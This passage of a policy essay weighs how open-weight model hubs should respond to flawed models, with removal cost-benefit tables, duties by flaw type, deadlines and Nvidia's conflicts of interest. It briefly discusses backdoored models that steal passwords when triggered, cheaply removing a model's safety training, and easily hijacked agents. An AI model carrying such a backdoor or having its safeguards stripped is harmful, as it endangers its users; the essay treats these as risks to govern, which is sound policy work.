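Their evidence suggests that a few models matter most. They counted search results for video models on Civitai and an archive of its content. Wan 2.x, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the results for sexual and other explicit models. These counts don't measure downloads, and much explicit material involves no abuse. Wan 2.x also accounted for 41% of the results for other models, so removing the whole family would affect many lawful users, far more than removing only the derivatives that people made for abuse.

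Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a much broader restriction, under which regulators or independent bodies would sort AI systems into three tiers of access. The public couldn't download models in the top tier, which are at or near the frontier of capability. If someone showed that a lower-tier model's safeguards could be removed, it would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. But Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. The safeguards of most open models could probably be removed today, so the rule would penalise open release in general rather than a flaw in a particular version.

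### Discretion under published terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not recommend any policy, but it describes a milder option. Hubs can set terms of service that let them remove models modified for harmful purposes. According to the report, removal is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, although motivated people can still find copies.

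Most hubs outside Australia largely leave decisions about lawful models to their staff's discretion. This lets staff respond to new kinds of flaw without waiting for a legislature. It also lets them do nothing, as when Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after Thiel's findings. Uploaders can read in the published terms what a hub may remove, but someone who reports a flaw can't use those terms to insist on an answer.

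### Duties on developers and deployers

Because developers can prevent flaws that hubs can only respond to, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the risk management before release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. It sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or gradual release and a red zone for no release. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last.

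Tse and colleagues give hubs a supporting role, calling them the "natural point" for controls such as identity checks because the developer no longer stands between the model and its users. If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, they say the response must shift to the wider ecosystem, but they don't specify when a hub should flag, gate or delist it.

Chae and colleagues propose that a model come with a "safety card" that records its ancestry, how its developer trained it to behave safely and how it performed in safety tests. They also propose clearer rules on use and stronger licences. This would help a company choose a model. But if someone finds a flaw two years later, the card is useful only if someone updates it, and the developer may no longer maintain the model by then.

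Deployers, unlike developers and hubs, can replace copies already in use. In late July the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, from their systems, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. A similar order could require agencies to replace a backdoored model within a week, but the government can't easily give such orders to a hobbyist with a laptop. The order, like the Berlin complaint about DeepSeek's app, is also based partly on a concern about data in China that doesn't apply to downloaded weights.

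### No new duty beyond illegal content

Hubs and many technology companies oppose new limits on open models. Their main joint statement is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by 2 August. The signatories include the model distributors Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama, as well as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

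The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", because open models help defenders and let more people find and fix flaws. They prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

The letter doesn't mention delisting or hubs' duties. It might be compatible with a duty to act on a flaw that anyone can reproduce in a named version, since such a flaw has been demonstrated even if it hasn't yet caused harm. Hugging Face and GitHub could settle the question by stating whether they would accept such a duty.

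Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also signed the letter (Fortune, 2026). He argues that attackers already use AI agents without guardrails and that "defenders need the same capabilities" (ECNS, *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals*, 2026). A Brookings commentary, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), adds that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones.

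These objections are strong against a rule that every open model must refuse as reliably as a closed one, but weak against removing a model that secretly steals passwords, because defenders don't need that model either. So the right duty depends on the flaw, and a hub needs some way to compare the harm a measure would prevent with the use it would block.

### When removal is worth the cost

As an illustration, suppose another 100,000 people would download a model with weak safeguards from one hub. If 1% of them intend to misuse it, and 80% of those 1,000 would find another copy if the hub removed the model, removal would stop 200 misusers. If 10% of the 99,000 legitimate users couldn't find a substitute, 9,900 people would lose access.

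Removal therefore blocks 49.5 legitimate uses for each misuse it prevents. It is worthwhile only if preventing one misuse matters more than about 50 lost legitimate uses. In general, the break-even number is:

n(1 − p) / (p(1 − f))

In the table, p is the share of downloads made for misuse, f is the share of misusers who find another copy, and n is the share of legitimate users who find no substitute. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions.

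| Illustrative case | Misuses stopped | Legitimate uses lost | Legitimate uses lost per misuse stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 200 | 9,900 | 49.5 |
| 40% of misusers find another copy | 600 | 9,900 | 16.5 |
| 95% of misusers find another copy | 50 | 9,900 | 198 |
| 1% of legitimate users find no substitute | 200 | 990 | 5 |
| Half of all downloads are for misuse | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |

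Whether a hub can justify removing a model depends most on the share of downloads that are for misuse. If people mostly use the model for abuse, the hub can justify removing it even if nearly everyone who wants it finds another copy. Removing a general chat model is much harder to justify.

Nobody has measured how many misusers find another copy, but we have some evidence on how many copies exist. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight hubs, all advertised by their makers for uses that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. About 41% were copies that a hub had taken from another site, and 12% were still available after a ban on their original hub. These figures count models rather than users, so they neither confirm nor refute the 80% assumption. The collection is also very broad. About 38% of the models infringed intellectual property, for example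 by imitating protected characters, which is far less serious than making abuse images.

Models can be copied to other sites very quickly. CivArchive, a site that catalogues models from other hubs, publishes no content policy. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and Wang and colleagues found that 79% of the models in their sample that CivArchive added that month were added the next day.

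But CivArchive relies on other sites to store the files. The researchers traced 3,820 of them to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could make many banned models harder to find by reviewing those accounts. The share of misusers who find another copy depends partly on what other hubs do, and would fall if the hubs acted together.

A misuser might also switch to a different model that works just as well. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring a model's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what is already available. If 99% of misusers could get the same result elsewhere, removal would stop only ten of them, with 990 legitimate uses lost for each one stopped. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If every hub decided that its own copy made no difference, none would remove anything.

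The formula doesn't account for how bad a misuse is. Asking 50 hobbyists to find another image generator seems fair if a typical misuse is a fake nude of a classmate, but not if it is a tasteless joke. Averages also obscure rare disasters, since one person who got real help with a biological weapon could do more harm than the other 999 misusers combined. But removing the model is least likely to stop someone that determined.

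A hub should also compare each measure with the next milder one, not only with doing nothing. Suppose a gate would stop 100 misusers who won't identify themselves but also put off 990 legitimate users, or about ten for each misuser stopped. Full removal would stop another 100 misusers but shut out another 8,910 legitimate users, or about 89 for each additional misuser stopped. A hub could reasonably choose the gate over removal.

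### Why a backdoor is different

The trade-off changes when the people who download a model are also its victims. Suppose a model has a backdoor that steals passwords and would harm 1,000 of the 100,000 people who download it. None of them wants the backdoor, so few would look for another copy if they knew why the hub had removed the model. If none did, removal would protect all 1,000 victims. If 10% of the other 99,000 found no substitute, removal would leave 9,900 people without a model, or about ten for each victim protected, compared with 50 in the misuse case.

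A patch makes the choice even easier. Suppose the developer uploads a patched version and the hub makes it the default. If 90% of downloads are then of the patched version, it protects 900 of the 1,000 people. If it breaks something for 1% of those who receive it, 900 apps need repair, or one for each person protected. Their owners can go back to the old version while they fix the problem.

The other 10,000 downloads come from programs that request the old version by name, and the backdoor would still harm 100 of their users. If the hub blocked that version, most owners could switch to the patched one by changing a line of code. If 5% couldn't use the patched version, 500 people would lose access, or five for each victim protected. Preventing the theft of one person's passwords seems to justify five people losing access, so the hub should eventually block the old version too.

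This reasoning assumes that the patch works, which is hard to confirm for a backdoor. Before a hub makes a patched version the default, someone other than the developer should at least check that the known trigger no longer works.

### A duty that depends on the flaw

A legal duty could require stronger action where removal protects many people and inconveniences few legitimate users. The duty would apply only to versions on the hub's own site. The developer would remain responsible for making a patch, and the hub for bringing it to users' attention.

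| Known flaw | If a patch exists | If no patch exists |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the file | Block the infected version at once and offer the clean one | Block at once, then delist |
| Confirmed backdoor | Default to the patched version, then block the old one | Block until someone fixes it, or delist |
| Agent that attackers can easily hijack | Flag the old version and default to the patched one | Flag, with the test result |
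| Weak resistance to misuse | Flag the old version and default to the patched one | Flag, and gate if the model adds a serious danger |
| Abuse images in the training data | Offer the retrained model and delist the old one | Delist |

The table leaves out models that work as their makers intended, such as those without guardrails, because the hub's content rules cover them. Under those rules, the hub should delist models made for abuse.

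If a model is weak at resisting misuse, the platform would normally have to do no more than gate access to it. A high jailbreak rate alone wouldn't justify delisting. Delisting might be justified if an independent tester found that the model gave ordinary users substantial help with mass killing that they couldn't get elsewhere, because even a small reduction in access could then outweigh large drawbacks.

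GitHub already follows a similar order of steps for software that has both harmful and legitimate uses. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* allows people to publish malware and attack code for research, but not to use the site in direct support of unlawful attacks. If attackers widely abuse a research project, GitHub may restrict that copy of it. It usually puts the material behind a login and disables or removes it only as a last resort. It contacts the owner where possible, makes restrictions temporary where feasible and offers an appeal.

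GitHub treats its subsidiary npm differently because people use npm mainly to install and run code, not to study it. A model hub serves both purposes, since researchers download models to examine them and companies' servers fetch the same files automatically. A hub could therefore block ordinary and automatic downloads of a backdoored model while keeping it in the researchers' archive suggested earlier.

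GitHub's threshold for action is less suitable for models. GitHub restricts research material only in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", so a model hub with the same policy could leave a confirmed backdoor online until attackers had used it many times. Lawmakers should copy GitHub's preference for limited, temporary measures but require hubs to act before the damage is widespread.

### Who confirms a flaw, and how quickly

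Toh and Jain compare three possible judges for their access tiers. Developers are fast, but nobody checks their decisions. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute.

The best judge of a flaw depends on the evidence. A hub's own staff can confirm malicious code, and they can test for a backdoor if the report includes the trigger. They are less able to tell whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, so the hub should flag the disputed result and ask an independent tester to check it before imposing a gate. Public institutes can test only a few models, so regulators could also accredit universities and private laboratories. The hub might pay for the test, but it shouldn't choose the tester, because the tester would then have a reason to please it.

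Deadlines should reflect how quickly people could get hurt and how long the test takes. For example, the law could set these limits:

| Report | First action | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Block within 24 hours of confirming it | Within 7 days |
| Backdoor with a working trigger | Temporary block within 3 days | Within 30 days |
| Hijacking or weak resistance to misuse | Flag within 14 days if staff can repeat the test | Within 90 days |

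These periods are only suggestions, but the United States already sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images published without consent. A longer period for changes in a model's behaviour would give the developer time to produce a patch. If attackers start exploiting the flaw, the shorter deadlines should apply.

Sometimes a hub must act before anyone has confirmed a flaw. Suppose a respected security team reports that a popular model is stealing passwords, but staff need two days to repeat the test. The hub should be able to block downloads for up to three days. The block should end automatically unless a tester has confirmed the flaw or found enough evidence to justify an extension. Otherwise, a temporary block could become permanent because nobody looked at it again.

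Blocking a model by mistake for a short time usually does little harm. If a model has 100,000 downloads spread evenly over a year, a three-day block affects about 820 of them, and most of those users can come back later. A company that needs a new server during those three days may suffer more, so it should be able to request an urgent exemption unless the report concerns malware.

A developer should be able to appeal a block, and a person who reports a flaw should be able to appeal a hub's decision to do nothing. If only developers could appeal, hubs could avoid most disputes by leaving flawed models online. In either case, someone who didn't make the original decision should review the evidence, and an outside body should hear any further appeal.

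### Nvidia's promise and other conflicts of interest

If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a company with a large stake in open models will control removals on the biggest model hub. Nvidia sells the chips that run many open models, and it says it is the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. It has also been an investor in Hugging Face since 2023, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.93B*. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia warned in a securities filing that government restrictions could harm both its business and the platform.

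Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tried to reassure developers when he announced the deal. Besides promising to stay open to every model builder, he said developers could choose their own models, software, cloud services and chips, and nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. Gizmodo points out that in January Hugging Face's own executives described the company's neutrality as its strength.

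Huang's promise doesn't cover decisions about flaws. Nvidia could keep it and still respond slowly to a report about one of its own models, or put a prominent warning on a competitor's. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises a related concern, whether Nvidia will use the site to steer developers towards its products. Even an accurate warning on a flawed model could do that if it linked to a "safer" Nvidia model.

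Huang resigned on 12 November and gave up his board seat. According to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*, the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company until the board finds a permanent successor. The new chair said he expected Nvidia's "customer commitments" to continue without interruption. He may have meant to include Hugging Face, but he didn't mention it. Huang's promise in a blog post was never much protection, and he can no longer ensure that Nvidia keeps it.

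A binding commitment would be better. If the US Justice Department's inquiry finds that the deal threatens competition, the department could seek conditions that cover model removals as well as access to chips. For instance, an outside reviewer could decide disputed reports about models from Nvidia and its direct competitors. Hugging Face could also publish its decision on each report and how long it took, so outsiders could check whether it treated Nvidia's models more leniently.

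Companies that sell closed models have the opposite incentive. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown, and notes that none of them had signed the July letter when it first appeared. Google and OpenAI signed later, so commercial interest doesn't fully predict a company's position. Z.ai would also benefit from a lenient threshold in the framework it helped write, because it could release more of its own models.

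Requiring a repeatable test makes the motives of people who report flaws matter less. If a trigger makes a model steal passwords, it doesn't matter whether a competitor reported it. But motives still affect which models people test. A hub that waits for reports may receive many about its owner's competitors' models and very few about its owner's, so some of the independent testers should choose popular models at random.
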